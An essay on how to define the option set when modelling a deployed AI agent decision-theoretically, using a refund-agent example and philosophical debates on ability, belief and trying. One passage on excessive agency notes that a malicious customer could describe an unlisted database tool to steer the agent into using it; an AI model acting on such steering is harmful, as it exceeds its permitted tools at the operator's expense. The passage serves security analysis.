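# How to specify the options available to a deployed AI agent in decision-theoretic models

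## Why a model of an AI agent needs a set of options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Its models take the alternatives open to the agent, called its *options*, score each one by how good its possible results are and how likely the agent thinks they are, and predict or recommend the option with the best score. All the options in one decision problem make up the *option set*, and the agent chooses exactly one of them. Textbook problems come with their options given, but someone modeling an AI agent at work in a company's software has to work them out, and there is more than one sensible way to do so.

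### What a deployed agent is

A deployed AI agent is a language model, which by itself only takes in and produces text, together with software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that use tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. It lists customer service as one use. Engineers call the software around the model the scaffolding or the *harness*. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, coordinates tool calls and returns results. According to the guide, anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the language model together.

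A developer writes a definition of each tool, giving its name, purpose and inputs, and the harness sends these definitions to the language model along with the user's message. To use a tool, the language model emits a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The harness runs the operation, or refuses to, and adds the result to the conversation. The language model then continues, and the process repeats until it stops requesting tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The language model sees only a tool's description and results, not the code behind it, so the description it sees can stay the same long after the operation has broken.

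An *output* is whatever the language model emits at one step, whether a message or the text of a tool call. Knowing an output is not enough to know its effect. Anthropic's testing guide describes a flight-booking agent that ends a conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. A tester has to check the airline's database to find out whether a reservation exists.

### What a decision-theoretic model contains

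A decision-theoretic model of such an agent has four parts: credences, utilities, an option set and a choice rule. *Credences* are degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities. *Utilities* are numbers for how much the agent values each possible outcome. The choice rule turns the scores of the options into a prediction of what the agent will choose. Using the decision-theoretic model requires only that the agent's choices are regular enough for credences and utilities to predict them, so it doesn't depend on settling the dispute over whether a language model has beliefs in any deeper sense.

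The score is the option's *expected utility*, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by the agent's credences. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, writes it in this form:

EU(A) = Σ P(O|A) · U(O)

Here A is a proposition, such as "I refund this purchase", and O ranges over the possible outcomes. P(O|A) is the agent's credence in an outcome given that A is true, and U(O) is the utility of that outcome. If A leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 2, its expected utility is 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 2 = 6. (Causal decision theory, a rival school, replaces P(O|A) with a more complicated quantity, but Hedden notes that the difference has no bearing on the problem of options.)

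The formula allows A to be any proposition, including one the agent cannot make true. Hedden's example is the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Its expected utility is far higher than that of anything a person would normally plan to do in an afternoon, but there is no sense in which anyone ought to bring it about now. The proposition that someone discovered the cure and also put $10,000 in Hedden's bank account has an even higher expected utility, and Hedden points out that there may be no proposition with the highest expected utility. Even if there is one, telling an agent to bring it about would be useless.

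The formula ranks options but doesn't specify which options to rank. In roulette, the rules of the game determine the options, which are the bets they allow. Hedden complains that philosophers have worked hard on the ranking but mostly neglected the question of what an agent's options are outside such games. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) argues that even if we know all of a rational agent's credences and utilities, we can't predict what it will do unless we also know which alternatives it is comparing.

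One might hope that a looser choice rule would soften the problem. The simplest rule picks the option with the highest expected utility every time. Language models vary from run to run, however, and researchers who model them often prefer a rule that gives every option some chance. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers the *softmax* rule as an example:

Pr(A) = exp(EU(A)/β) / Σ exp(EU(B)/β)

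The sum in the denominator runs over every option B in the option set, and β controls how noisy the choice is. The denominator brings back the difficulty, because adding or removing an option changes the predicted probability of every other option, even though the agent's beliefs and values have not changed.

Experimenters can avoid the difficulty because they choose which responses to allow. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave language models descriptions of patients and allowed three responses: ill, not ill, or defer the decision. They also asked for the probability of illness, and used a softmax rule to estimate how heavily each language model weighed a missed illness or a deferral against a false alarm. The prompt had fixed the options before the estimation began, whereas an agent with a dozen tools and a shell has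 no such predefined set.

### Three candidates for the option set

An action is *listed* if it is named in the agent's tool definitions or instructions. An action is *represented* if the agent considers it and has a credence above zero that it is feasible, whether or not it is. An action is *available* if the agent can produce an output that would bring it about in its present environment.

Writers on AI agents usually speak of an "action space", a term that tends to blur the difference between the options listed for an agent and those available to it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built to a common standard for connecting software to language models, defines an agent's action space by its tools. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as whatever the agent can reach: its tools, its permissions, and the systems it can communicate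 with. The two definitions agree in a well-maintained deployment, but they differ when an agent has a tool without the permission needed to use it, or a permission that no tool description mentions.

The idea of a represented action comes from the philosophy of human choice. *Options as mentalia* (2026) observes that economists and decision scientists mostly treat options as part of the external world. On that view, the option set of someone choosing where to take a partner for dinner includes every restaurant in town, even those the person has never heard of. The paper proposes that options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents "take to be feasible for themselves". An option can then be missing because the agent considered the action and judged it infeasible, or because the agent never had the action in mind, which is called *unawareness*. The account is about minds,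 and whether it extends to software is debatable, but the minimum it requires of an agent is the capacity to select among competing courses of behaviour from within.

Computer scientists have also modelled unawareness. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which each action moves the world from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The extended model specifies, for each state, which actions the decision maker can perform and which of those it is aware of. For example, a newcomer to a video game tries the arrow keys without knowing that the game also responds to eye movements. A special "explore" action gives the decision maker a chance of discovering more actions. AI agents both overlook actions they can perform and believe in actions that don't exist. This model can represent only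 the first mistake, because the actions the decision maker is aware of are always among those it can perform.

### The refund agent

Suppose an agent answers customers of an online shop, and a customer wants a refund for a faulty kettle. The agent's tool definitions list two tools, one that refunds a purchase and one that escalates the case to a human employee. The refund tool needs a credential, a kind of digital key, to reach the payment system. The company has revoked that credential, but nobody has changed the tool's description, so the agent's credence that the tool works is 0.95.

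The harness also accepts calls to a general database tool, which the company set up for other purposes and left out of this agent's tool definitions and instructions. A correctly written call to it would add store credit to the customer's account. The language model can output that call, but the agent has not considered it.

The agent's utilities are 10 for a completed refund, 8 for store credit, 6 for escalation and 4 for a refund call that fails. The table sorts the refund agent's three actions and adds two from other agents to fill the remaining cases.

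| Action | Listed | Represented | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate the case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund the purchase | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grant store credit | No | No | Yes |
| Telephone a customer (another agent, which wrongly takes itself to have a telephone tool) | No | Yes | No |
| Print a return label (another agent, which overlooks this tool among two hundred; the printing service has closed) | Yes | No | No |

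In each of the last three rows, a different property holds without the other two. The telephone case is an example of *tool hallucination*, in which an agent calls, or claims to have used, a tool that does not exist or cannot do the job.

The prediction of what the refund agent will do depends on which set of options the model uses. With the listed set, a refund at 10 beats escalation at 6, so the model predicts a completed refund. That cannot happen, because the payment system will reject the call. With the available set, using the refund tool can only produce a failed call at 4, so store credit wins at 8, and the model predicts that the agent will choose an option it does not represent. A cautious modeller might keep only the actions that are both represented and available. That leaves only escalation, so the model predicts that the agent will escalate at once.

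The agent actually calls the refund tool, gets an error, and then escalates. The error arrives as an ordinary tool result marked as a failed call, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents. Neither the listed set nor the available set yields this sequence, and their overlap gives the right final action only because it leaves out the refund call. The represented set, which here has the same members as the listed set, gives the right first action but the wrong result. These mismatches arise partly because "refund the purchase" and "call the refund tool" are different actions, and the agent can do only the second. The full calculation, which includes the 0.95, has to treat them as separate actions.

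A softmax rule also needs a set of options. The utility of escalating immediately is 6 in all three sets, but its probability differs. With β = 1, and if each option is certain to deliver its utility, that probability is about 0.02 on the listed set, 0.12 on the available set and 1 on the overlap.

The example matches a puzzle that Schwarz raises about human agents. Someone believes that her options are A and B, when in fact they are A and C, and both B and C are better than A. Decision theory should arguably not predict C, since she is not aware of it, and it should not predict B, since she cannot do it. The refund agent is in this position if A is escalation, B is the refund and C is store credit. Different philosophers have argued that her options are the acts she can perform, those she believes she can perform, or those she knows she can perform, and each view has drawbacks.

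### What such models are for

One use of a decision-theoretic model is to predict an AI agent's behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. From some of the answers they inferred a single degree of belief, or credence, per case and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable language models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the credences in a decision-theoretic model can help predict behaviour. But every question came with its permitted answers, so the result does not cover the harder situation in which the observer must also guess the options.

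Utilities carry over less reliably from one set of options to another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted utilities that predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. They then offered the same outcomes as rewards for good essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Blind judges preferred the work done for the highly valued reward 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, although telling the models to try hard did improve the work. The models had two named options in the first task but could write any text in the second, and the utilities fitted to the first did not help predict what they did in the second. Measured beliefs can also fail to show up in behaviour. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in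 *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that agents in simple grid worlds often represent the state of the world, and the value of their actions, more reliably than their behaviour reflects.

A set of options also helps us judge an agent's choices. Hedden imagines a person who gives rat poison to a friend with a headache, justifiably believing the pills are painkillers. In one sense of "ought", the person did what they ought to have done, and by that standard the refund agent's first call was also sensible. The fault lay with whoever revoked the credential without updating the description. Judges can also be wrong about which options an agent has. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the solution the test was written to accept.

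Risk assessment is concerned with what an agent could do, rather than what it will probably do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a software-security foundation's catalogue of weaknesses, attributes harm from agents to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Its examples include functions that the system does not need for its intended job, such as the refund agent's database tool. A forecast of how the agent will handle the kettle can omit store credit, since the agent is unaware of it. A security review must include store credit, because a malicious customer who knows about the tool could make the agent aware of it by describing it in a message.

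## Actual, believed and known abilities as options

None of the option sets in the refund example yielded the agent's actual behavior, which is to call the refund tool, get an error and then escalate. Philosophers have met the same difficulty with human agents. Hedden examines three theories, on which a person's options are the things she can do, the things she believes she can do, or the things she knows she can do. What a person can do corresponds to an AI agent's available actions. What she believes she can do is close to its represented actions, although belief requires more than a credence above zero. What she knows she can do falls within the overlap of the two. Hedden rejects all three theories, and his reasons matter for forecasting an agent that misjudges its own abilities.

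### The jobs of the subjective "ought"

Hedden writes about the subjective "ought", which depends on what a person believes about the world. In this sense, the person who mistook rat poison for painkillers ought to have handed over the pills. The objective "ought" depends on what would in fact turn out best.

Hedden holds that the subjective "ought" should do three things. It should guide action, so a person should usually be in a position to know what she ought to do, even if she never thinks about it. It should support evaluation, so that people who do what they subjectively ought to do are exempt from blame or the charge of irrationality. It should also help predict behaviour, because if we know what someone believes and wants, and assume she is rational, we expect her to do what she subjectively ought to do. Hedden doesn't make this prediction when there is evidence that the person is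 irrational in some relevant way, for example because she has a bias that behavioural economists have documented.

From these jobs he derives three requirements on options:

- The *ability constraint*: something is an option for an agent only if she is able to do it.
- The *belief constraint*: something is an option for an agent only if she believes she is able to do it.
- The *supervenience constraint*: if something is an option for an agent, it is an option for any agent with the same beliefs and desires.

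Hedden argues that each job, taken alone, supports all three requirements. A reader who thinks that guidance, blame and prediction call for different senses of "ought" should therefore still accept all three. We can also assess his arguments about prediction on their own.

### Jane at the creek

Jane is hiking when she comes to a creek. She can in fact ford it there, head upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. Fording would be best, because she could carry on without a detour. But the water is mid-thigh deep and flowing fast, and she seriously doubts that she can ford it there.

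If Jane's options are whatever she is able to do, fording has the highest expected utility, and the theory predicts that she will ford the creek. Hedden points out that nobody who knew about her doubts, and took her to be rational, would expect that. She is also in no position to know that she ought to ford it, and it would be bizarre to call her irrational for staying on the bank. The formula for expected utility explains what has gone wrong. It weights each outcome by its probability given that the option is carried out, and "Jane fords the creek" already implies that she reaches the other side. So

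P(Jane tries and fails | Jane fords the creek) = 0

and the outcome she fears most drops out of the calculation, however likely she thinks it is.

Hedden attributes this theory to the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis. A post on Schwarz's blog, *What are our options? (again)*, objects that Lewis's definition was stricter. Lewis required options to be the most detailed propositions that the agent can make true at will, and to form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true in every possible situation. Fording fails this test. It implies that Jane is strong enough to cross, so her other options would have to include her strength too, and then no option would cover the situations in which she is too weak. Lewis's definition therefore correctly excludes fording the creek, but the post argues that it has the opposite fault, because in many situations nothing qualifies as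 an option. For example, the refund agent's credential is dead whatever the agent does, so the agent can make it true that it escalates the case and the credential is dead. Its most detailed options would all include the dead credential, and none would cover the possibility that the tool works, to which the agent gives a credence of 0.95.

Now suppose that Jane is confident that she can ford the creek, but she is wrong. If her options are whatever she believes she can do, fording the creek is her best option, so the theory predicts that she will do it. Hedden objects that we wouldn't predict that someone will do what she is unable to do. The theory would also give her useless guidance and expose her to criticism for failing to do something impossible. Defining her options by what she ought to believe about her abilities doesn't help, because good evidence can mislead.

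His argument about prediction is sound for whether Jane gets across, but less persuasive for what she chooses. An observer who knew of her misplaced confidence would expect her to step into the water, and her believed abilities explain why she does. Predictions based on believed abilities go wrong only when the forecaster assumes that choosing an option means succeeding at it.

Requiring knowledge seems to solve both problems, since it excludes what Jane doubts she can do as well as what she can't do. To test this theory, Hedden gives Jane a twin with the same beliefs and desires, who faces her own creek. Both are confident that they can cross, but only Jane is able to. Jane knows that she can ford the creek, while Twin Jane merely believes it. If turning back is the best option that Twin Jane knows she has, the theory predicts that Jane will wade in and her twin will go home. Hedden finds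 this bizarre, because their minds are the same. If they behaved differently, at least one of them would seem not to be in control of her actions. The example counts against the theory of actual abilities for the same reason. Twin Jane also gets worse guidance, since she has no way of telling that fording isn't one of her options.

This prediction is false for software. Suppose two copies of the refund agent have the same language model, settings, instructions and conversation, but one is in a shop where the credential works and the other is in a shop that has revoked it. The language model's output depends on the text it receives and on chance, so the two copies are equally likely to call the refund tool until an error message arrives. A forecaster who uses known abilities will wrongly expect a refund call in the first shop and immediate escalation in the second.

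*Options as mentalia* gives another reason to doubt any theory that starts from what is possible in the world and removes whatever the agent doesn't know about. A painter deciding what to paint isn't choosing from existing alternatives, and some options people consider come from imagination or misunderstanding. Removing some of the refund agent's available actions will never leave us with the completed refund, which is the result it is aiming for.

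| Theory of options | Ability constraint | Belief constraint | Supervenience constraint | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual abilities | Meets | Fails | Fails | Jane can ford the creek but doubts it |
| Believed abilities | Fails | Meets | Meets | Jane is confident of fording it but can't |
| Known abilities | Meets | Meets | Fails | Jane and her twin are equally confident, and only Jane can |

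According to Koon's *Options Must Be External* (2020), Hedden withdrew the belief constraint in a footnote to a 2015 book, having found no answer to the objection that, under this constraint, decision theory can't accommodate an agent's uncertainty about what her options are. Koon gives the example of a narrow tightrope across a canyon. An agent believes, without being certain, that she can walk it, and in fact she can. Walking it then satisfies both the ability constraint and the belief constraint, so she might face blame for choosing a safer route, even though that choice seems reasonable given the risk.

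Mullen (2018) replaces belief with certainty, proposing that an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. Schwarz doubts that agents often have such certainty, because whether an agent can do something is contingent, and her evidence rarely rules out every way in which she might be unable to do it. The withdrawal does little damage to Hedden's theory, because he had already noted, crediting the philosopher Heather Logue, that the ability and supervenience constraints might be enough to support it. Koon, however, believes no theory can satisfy both of those constraints.

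### A missing option and a mistaken one

Unlike Jane, who makes one mistake at a time, the agent in Schwarz's A/B/C puzzle both overlooks C and wrongly believes she can do B. Similarly, the refund agent overlooks store credit and wrongly believes it can refund the purchase.

The three theories that Hedden rejects therefore make the same wrong predictions as in the refund example. The agent is predicted to offer store credit if its options are its actual abilities, to complete the refund if they are its believed abilities, and to escalate immediately if they are its known abilities. A forecaster who adds what the agent doesn't know to the option set, or removes what it falsely believes, will predict its first action less accurately.

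An option that an agent overlooks can also affect which of its other options is best. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, imagine someone who can choose A, B or C but is highly confident that he can choose only A or B. He thinks A is best if there are two options and B is best if there are three, which can be reasonable if the presence of C is a clue to his circumstances. By his own credences, A is likely to have the highest expected utility, but given that C is available, B has the highest expected utility.

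Isaacs and Levinstein recommend B. They propose that decision theory should use the agent's credences conditional on its true situation, meaning the credences, utilities and available acts it really has, even if it is unsure what they are. They argue that an engineer who couldn't make a robot certain about its own situation could still build it to choose this way. Their proposal is about how agents should choose and how to design them. Someone forecasting the behavior of an agent that hasn't been built this way should expect it to choose A.

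### Angels, imps and demons

Hedden's own theory is that options are decisions, such as the decision to ford the creek. He thinks this satisfies his requirements because the decisions an agent can make depend only on her beliefs and desires. He considers one threat to that claim from a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon monitors an agent's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a particular decision. She can't make that decision, even though she doesn't know the demon exists, but a mental duplicate without a demon can.

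Hedden replied in 2012 that someone in this position can't exercise her rational capacities, so the demands of rationality don't apply to her. Schwarz is inclined to agree that decision theory doesn't apply to such cases. But he argues that their mere possibility shows that the decisions an agent can make depend on facts outside her mind, which is the opposite of what Hedden wants to establish.

Koon thinks the exemption excuses far too much. He imagines a man deciding what to do with a small sum he has saved. The best decision would be to invest it wisely, a worse one would be to buy a dozen lottery tickets, and the worst would be to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will redirect the signals in his brain if he is about to choose the woodchipper, but she doesn't care what he does with his money. The man has no wish to die but has a gambling problem, so he buys the tickets, and the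 angel never intervenes. If her presence exempts him from the demands of rationality, nobody can criticise him for wasting his savings. Koon finds that plainly wrong, because the man could have invested them.

According to Koon, Hedden's 2015 book narrowed the exemption to cases in which the demon would block the option that looks best to the agent. Koon responds by replacing the angel with a mischievous imp, who doesn't want the man physically harmed but will stop him from investing. That leaves the lottery tickets and the woodchipper. Under the narrower exemption, the man is beyond criticism even if he jumps into the woodchipper. Koon concludes that a demon removes only the options it would block, and that the agent is still responsible for how he chooses among the rest. The supervenience constraint is incompatible with this conclusion, because what an angel or an imp is disposed to do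 is not part of the man's mental state.

Koon admits that his verdict has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose the man freely buys lottery tickets while falsely believing that he could have invested. He has taken the best option he really had, so he did as he ought, which makes it hard to explain why he still seems to deserve blame. Koon replies that some excuse is unavoidable once we accept the ability constraint, and that his is narrower than Hedden's. He also mentions that blame might be separated from ability, so that someone could be to blame for doing what he ought to have done.

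The dispute is about criticism and has little effect on forecasts. A man with these beliefs and a weakness for gambling will buy the tickets whether or not there is an angel. If he were about to invest, the imp would matter to a forecaster, but as outside interference, like a sudden illness.

### Koon's impossibility argument

Koon believes that Hedden should have worried more about an agent's duplicates than about the agent. He first weakens the supervenience constraint, so that two agents must have the same options only if they share their entire internal mental state, including whatever it contains besides beliefs and desires. He then argues that even this weaker version is incompatible with the ability constraint:

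1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a mental duplicate who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. That duplicate can't carry out any of the options it seems to have.
3. By the ability constraint, an agent who can't carry out any of its apparent options has no options.
4. So any agent, at any moment, could have a mental duplicate with no options.
5. By the supervenience constraint, an agent has no options if it could have a mental duplicate with none.
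6. So no agent has any options at any moment.

In the first step, an unseen bus or a lightning strike could take the demon's place for a human duplicate, and a power failure could do so for a software agent. Koon thinks that, apart from the steps that rest on the two constraints, only the second step is open to serious challenge. A critic might say that the duplicate has time to make a decision, if not to act on it. Koon answers that every action takes some time, even a mental one such as forming an intention, and the duplicate has none. He makes an exception for godlike beings who can act instantly. Hedden has accepted in another context that beings who need time to decide fall short of ideal rationality, but that doesn't help him here, because the argument concludes that such beings have no options at all, which is much worse than being imperfectly rational.

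One of the two constraints must therefore be false. Koon keeps the ability constraint because without it people would have to do impossible things, such as cure cancer last Tuesday, to meet their obligations, and anyone who died suddenly would be to blame for not carrying out her best option after her death. He rejects the supervenience constraint and concludes that options are *external*, meaning they depend on the world as well as the agent's mind.

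Koon's defence of the ability constraint is convincing for advice and blame but weaker for prediction. He argues that we should never expect a rational agent to do something beyond its abilities. That is true, but it rules out only forecasts of success, and Koon himself expects Twin Jane to try to ford the creek and fail. If we predict attempts, and use the facts about the creek to work out how they end, we never have to forecast an impossible act. We can then treat Jane, her twin and even the doomed duplicate as having the same tendency to choose until their circumstances make a difference.

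### Why options can't be transparent

Koon traces the conflict to an assumption behind all three of Hedden's jobs, which is that options are *transparent*, so that an agent is never mistaken about what they are. Transparency combines two principles:

- *Self-intimation*: whenever something is an option for an agent, she believes that it is.
- *Infallibility*: whenever an agent believes that something is an option for her, it is.

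If self-intimation fails, an agent's best option may be one she doesn't know about. She can't be guided towards it, it would be unfair to blame her for missing it, and a prediction that she will choose it will probably be false. If infallibility fails, the option she believes is best may be something she can't actually do. If she is rational, she will try it and fail, while the theory predicts that she will take the best of her real options. The refund agent violates both principles, since it doesn't know it can grant store credit and wrongly believes it can refund the purchase.

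Transparency guarantees the supervenience constraint that mental duplicates have the same options. Suppose two mental duplicates have transparent options, but one has an option that the other lacks. Because they are duplicates, either both believe they have it or neither does. If both do, one of them is mistaken, which violates infallibility. If neither does, one of them has an option it doesn't believe it has, which violates self-intimation.

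The reverse doesn't hold, because agents with the same mental state could have the same options and all be wrong about them. Koon therefore considers Jane unnecessary to the story of the twins. Twin Jane's false belief that she can cross is enough to undermine guidance, evaluation and prediction, whether or not anyone shares her mental state.

If options depend on abilities, they can't be transparent, because what an agent is able to do depends on what happens next, and nobody has infallible beliefs about the future. Koon infers that the subjective "ought" can never fill any of its three roles perfectly. On the best theory we can hope for, agents are seldom wrong about their options, and he thinks that treating simple bodily movements as the options would achieve this at least as well as treating decisions as the options.

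Koon's paper has drawn few direct replies, and its online record lists only three later works that cite it, on trying, the logic of action and updating beliefs. Other work does bear on his diagnosis. Schwarz denies that a theory based on the agent's own perspective has to make her certain of her options. It requires only that her choice could come from a process inside her that responds to her surroundings through her beliefs. Beliefs and desires can contribute to such a process even when she is unsure what she believes or wants, and Schwarz sees no reason to require more certainty about options. A language model choosing its next output seems to meet this modest requirement.

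Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Koon that agents can be wrong about what is available. In their example, John reaches for a $100 bill on the sidewalk, but his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital without the money. They see almost no hope that traditional decision theory can guide someone who is unsure of his available acts, but they conclude that its recommendations still hold and are harder to follow. They reason that people are also unsure of their own credences and utilities, so if decision theory applied only to agents who knew all these things, it would apply to no decision that any ordinary person has ever made.

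### Redescribing the option

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz looks for a way to keep both of the constraints that Koon presents as conflicting. They conflict because an agent's perspective is supposed to settle what she ought to do, and "ought" implies "can", so her perspective would also have to settle what she can do. Yet people are often wrong about what they can do. If Jones is lost in the woods and his phone is dead, it would be absurd to insist that he ought to consult the map on it, even if he doesn't know the phone is dead, though perhaps he ought to *try* to consult it.

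Schwarz develops the idea with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill is a physician whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill can't find out which is which, so she ought to give drug A. Schwarz then supposes that someone has secretly thrown away drug A and put drug C, the lethal one, in its packaging. Jill's perspective hasn't changed, but she can no longer give drug A. It looks as if we must say either that she ought to do something impossible or that what she ought to do has changed even though her perspective hasn't.

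Schwarz avoids the choice by saying that Jill ought to give the drug in drug A's packaging. She can do this whether or not anyone has tampered with it, and her evidence supports doing it in both cases. Even in Jackson's original case, her evidence leaves some small chance of a swap, which Schwarz puts at 0.01 per cent for illustration, so this more cautious description was already the better one. We say that she ought to give drug A because we normally ignore such remote possibilities. If drug A were in its packaging but had an unknown side effect, the option would not need a new description, because Jill could still give drug A.

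The refund tool is like the packaging, and its description is like the label. "Refund the purchase" corresponds to giving drug A, and "call the refund tool" to giving whatever the package contains. The two copies of the refund agent, with and without a working credential, can both call the tool, so they share an option that each can carry out, although its expected utility must now reflect the chance that the call will fail.

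The new description doesn't help with store credit. Schwarz's solution requires that an agent can identify everything it can do by some description it knows it can make true. The refund agent has such a description for the refund call but not for the database call, which it hasn't considered.

The solution doesn't fully escape Koon's argument either. The package might be empty, or Jill might have a seizure before she can open it. To allow for such possibilities, Schwarz describes the options more cautiously, until they are inner acts of trying or "willing". A Frankfurt demon could prevent even those. Schwarz accepts that no real agent has infallible knowledge of what it can will, but he treats the assumption that it does as a useful fiction. A well-designed agent could build this fiction into its reasoning, since it would gain little from doubting it. On this view, ability and supervenience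 can both hold within an agent's picture of its choice, though Koon is still right about the physical agent.

### Forecasts, blame and advice

A forecaster has to predict what the agent will choose and what will happen when it does. Ability matters for predicting the outcome, while supervenience matters for predicting the choice, because agents in the same mental state should make the same choice, or have the same probability of making it. Koon's contradiction arises when a single set of options has to satisfy both constraints, which a forecaster doesn't need to require. *Options as mentalia* observes that philosophers have written little about options and that most of it is normative. This helps explain why the requirement seems natural, since an option people can't carry out is useless for telling them what they ought to do.

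Advice also depends on what the adviser knows. A supervisor who knows that the credential no longer works would tell the refund agent to skip the refund call, and one who also knows about the database tool would suggest store credit. This advice is based on the agent's actual abilities and is correct in the sense of the objective "ought", but it can't be used to predict what an agent will do if the agent hasn't received it.

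Blame also raises the question of whether to judge agents by what they believe or by what they should have believed. Koon, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, distinguishes two kinds of subjective "ought". The *belief-relative* "ought" depends on the agent's actual beliefs, and the *evidence-relative* "ought" depends on what the agent ought to believe given its evidence. Koon would apply the belief constraint to the first. For the second, he proposes that something is an option only if the agent ought to believe, given its evidence, that it can do it. This allows us to criticise someone who misses her best option because she was careless with the evidence. Hedden prefers to use actual beliefs throughout. If someone acts sensibly on a belief she should not have held, he would criticise her for the belief and not for the action.

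In the refund example, the first call is reasonable by both standards, because the tool's description supports the agent's confidence. The two standards would give different results if the agent had failed to take into account an earlier message in the conversation that the credential had been revoked. Calling the tool would still be reasonable given the agent's beliefs, but given its evidence it ought to escalate. A forecaster should use the agent's beliefs to predict the call, while a developer deciding whether to fix the language model or the tool description needs to look at the evidence.

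The standards can also disagree about an option that the agent overlooks. Suppose an agent with two hundred tools misses the one that prints return labels and, unlike in the earlier example, the printing service is running. The tool's definition is in the text the agent received, so printing a label is an option by the evidence-relative standard, and we can fault the agent for missing it. It isn't an option by the belief-relative standard, and a forecaster shouldn't expect the agent to print a label. Store credit is different because nothing in the refund agent's instructions or tool definitions mentions the database, so neither standard gives us grounds to fault the agent for not offering it.

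## Counting the chance that an action fails

To predict an agent's choices from its beliefs, a forecaster has to describe the options so that the agent's doubts affect the options' expected utilities. Suppose a warning in the conversation lowers the refund agent's credence that its tool works from 0.95 to 0.1. If the option is described as "refund the purchase", its expected utility is still 10, because that description rules out failure, just as "Jane fords the creek" did. So however little the agent trusts its tool, the model predicts that it will prefer the refund to escalation, which has an expected utility of 6.

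If the option is "call the refund tool" instead, failure becomes one of its outcomes:

EU(call) = 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 4 = 4.6

This is less than 6, so the model now predicts escalation. At the original credence of 0.95, the call is worth 9.7, and the two actions are worth the same when the credence is one third. Both descriptions give the right first action above that credence, but only the second does below it.

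### The bus strike

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, illustrates the error with a choice between going to a movie and staying home with a book. He would enjoy the movie more, but he can only get there by bus, and he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the drivers are on strike. The possible strike surely matters to his decision, but it doesn't change the expected value of going to the movie, because that value is an average over what happens if he does go.

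Pollock uses the term *action omnipotence* for the assumption that agents can infallibly perform the actions they are choosing between. An action A satisfies this assumption only if the probability that the agent is able to try to do A and the probability that she does A if she tries are both 1. The standard examples in decision theory, such as taking a bottle of red wine to a dinner party, do not satisfy it.

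In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) imagines two levers that each deliver $100 when pulled, one of which sometimes jams. If the options are pulling one lever and pulling the other, they have the same expected utility, so decision theory permits either. But anyone who wants the money should try to pull the reliable lever, even if the other has only a 1 per cent chance of jamming.

### Looking for an action that cannot fail

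When an action might fail, practical decision analysts change the option, for example from going to the movie to trying to go. Pollock asks whether some class of actions is safe enough for this to work in general.

One candidate is basic movements, which a person performs directly rather than by doing something else. People make coffee by walking to the kitchen, filling the pot and so on, but they normally wiggle a finger directly. If options are basic movements, a broken coffee machine is no longer a problem, because it affects only what follows from the movements. But movements can fail too. In Pollock's example, someone is offered $10 to wiggle her left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle the right one, which is paralysed and may not have recovered by then. If her options are the two movements, she should choose the right finger even if it will probably still be paralysed.

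Treating the options as tryings handles this case well. If she is certain she can move her left finger, trying to move it is worth $10, and trying to move the right one is worth $100 times the chance that she will succeed. She should try to move the right finger only if that chance is above 0.1.

Pollock's counterexample to treating tryings as options involves a wooden block. He shows you the block, burns it up in an incinerator, and asks you to paint it red. He thinks that nothing you could do would count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone is what prevents you, since you would also be unable to try if he had tricked you and the block were intact. If the block had burned but you thought it was sitting among paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by switching them on. People may also be unable to try because they have no plan, no paint or no idea which block to paint. Since some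 time always passes between a decision and the action, nobody can be certain in advance that she will be able to try.

Holguín and Lederman (2024) dispute part of this in *Trying without fail*, arguing that people can try to do things they believe to be impossible, and that anyone who tries to try is already trying. If they are right, you can still try to paint the block even if you believe it has burned. The time lag is still a problem, because a person who dies or a program that shuts down before the time to act makes no attempt.

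Treating decisions as the options avoids much of the lag, because an agent can decide now to do something later, and whatever goes wrong in between is an outcome of the decision. Pollock had once suggested something like this, but he came to think that decisions have consequences that don't bear on the action. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, but running might do neither, because she might get excited about it and he would see that it was right. Deciding to go to the grocery store might also distract him all afternoon. That lowers the value of deciding to go, but he doesn't think it is relevant to whether he should go. He also mentions a doubt about whether an addicted smoker can genuinely decide to stop.

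### Pollock's measure

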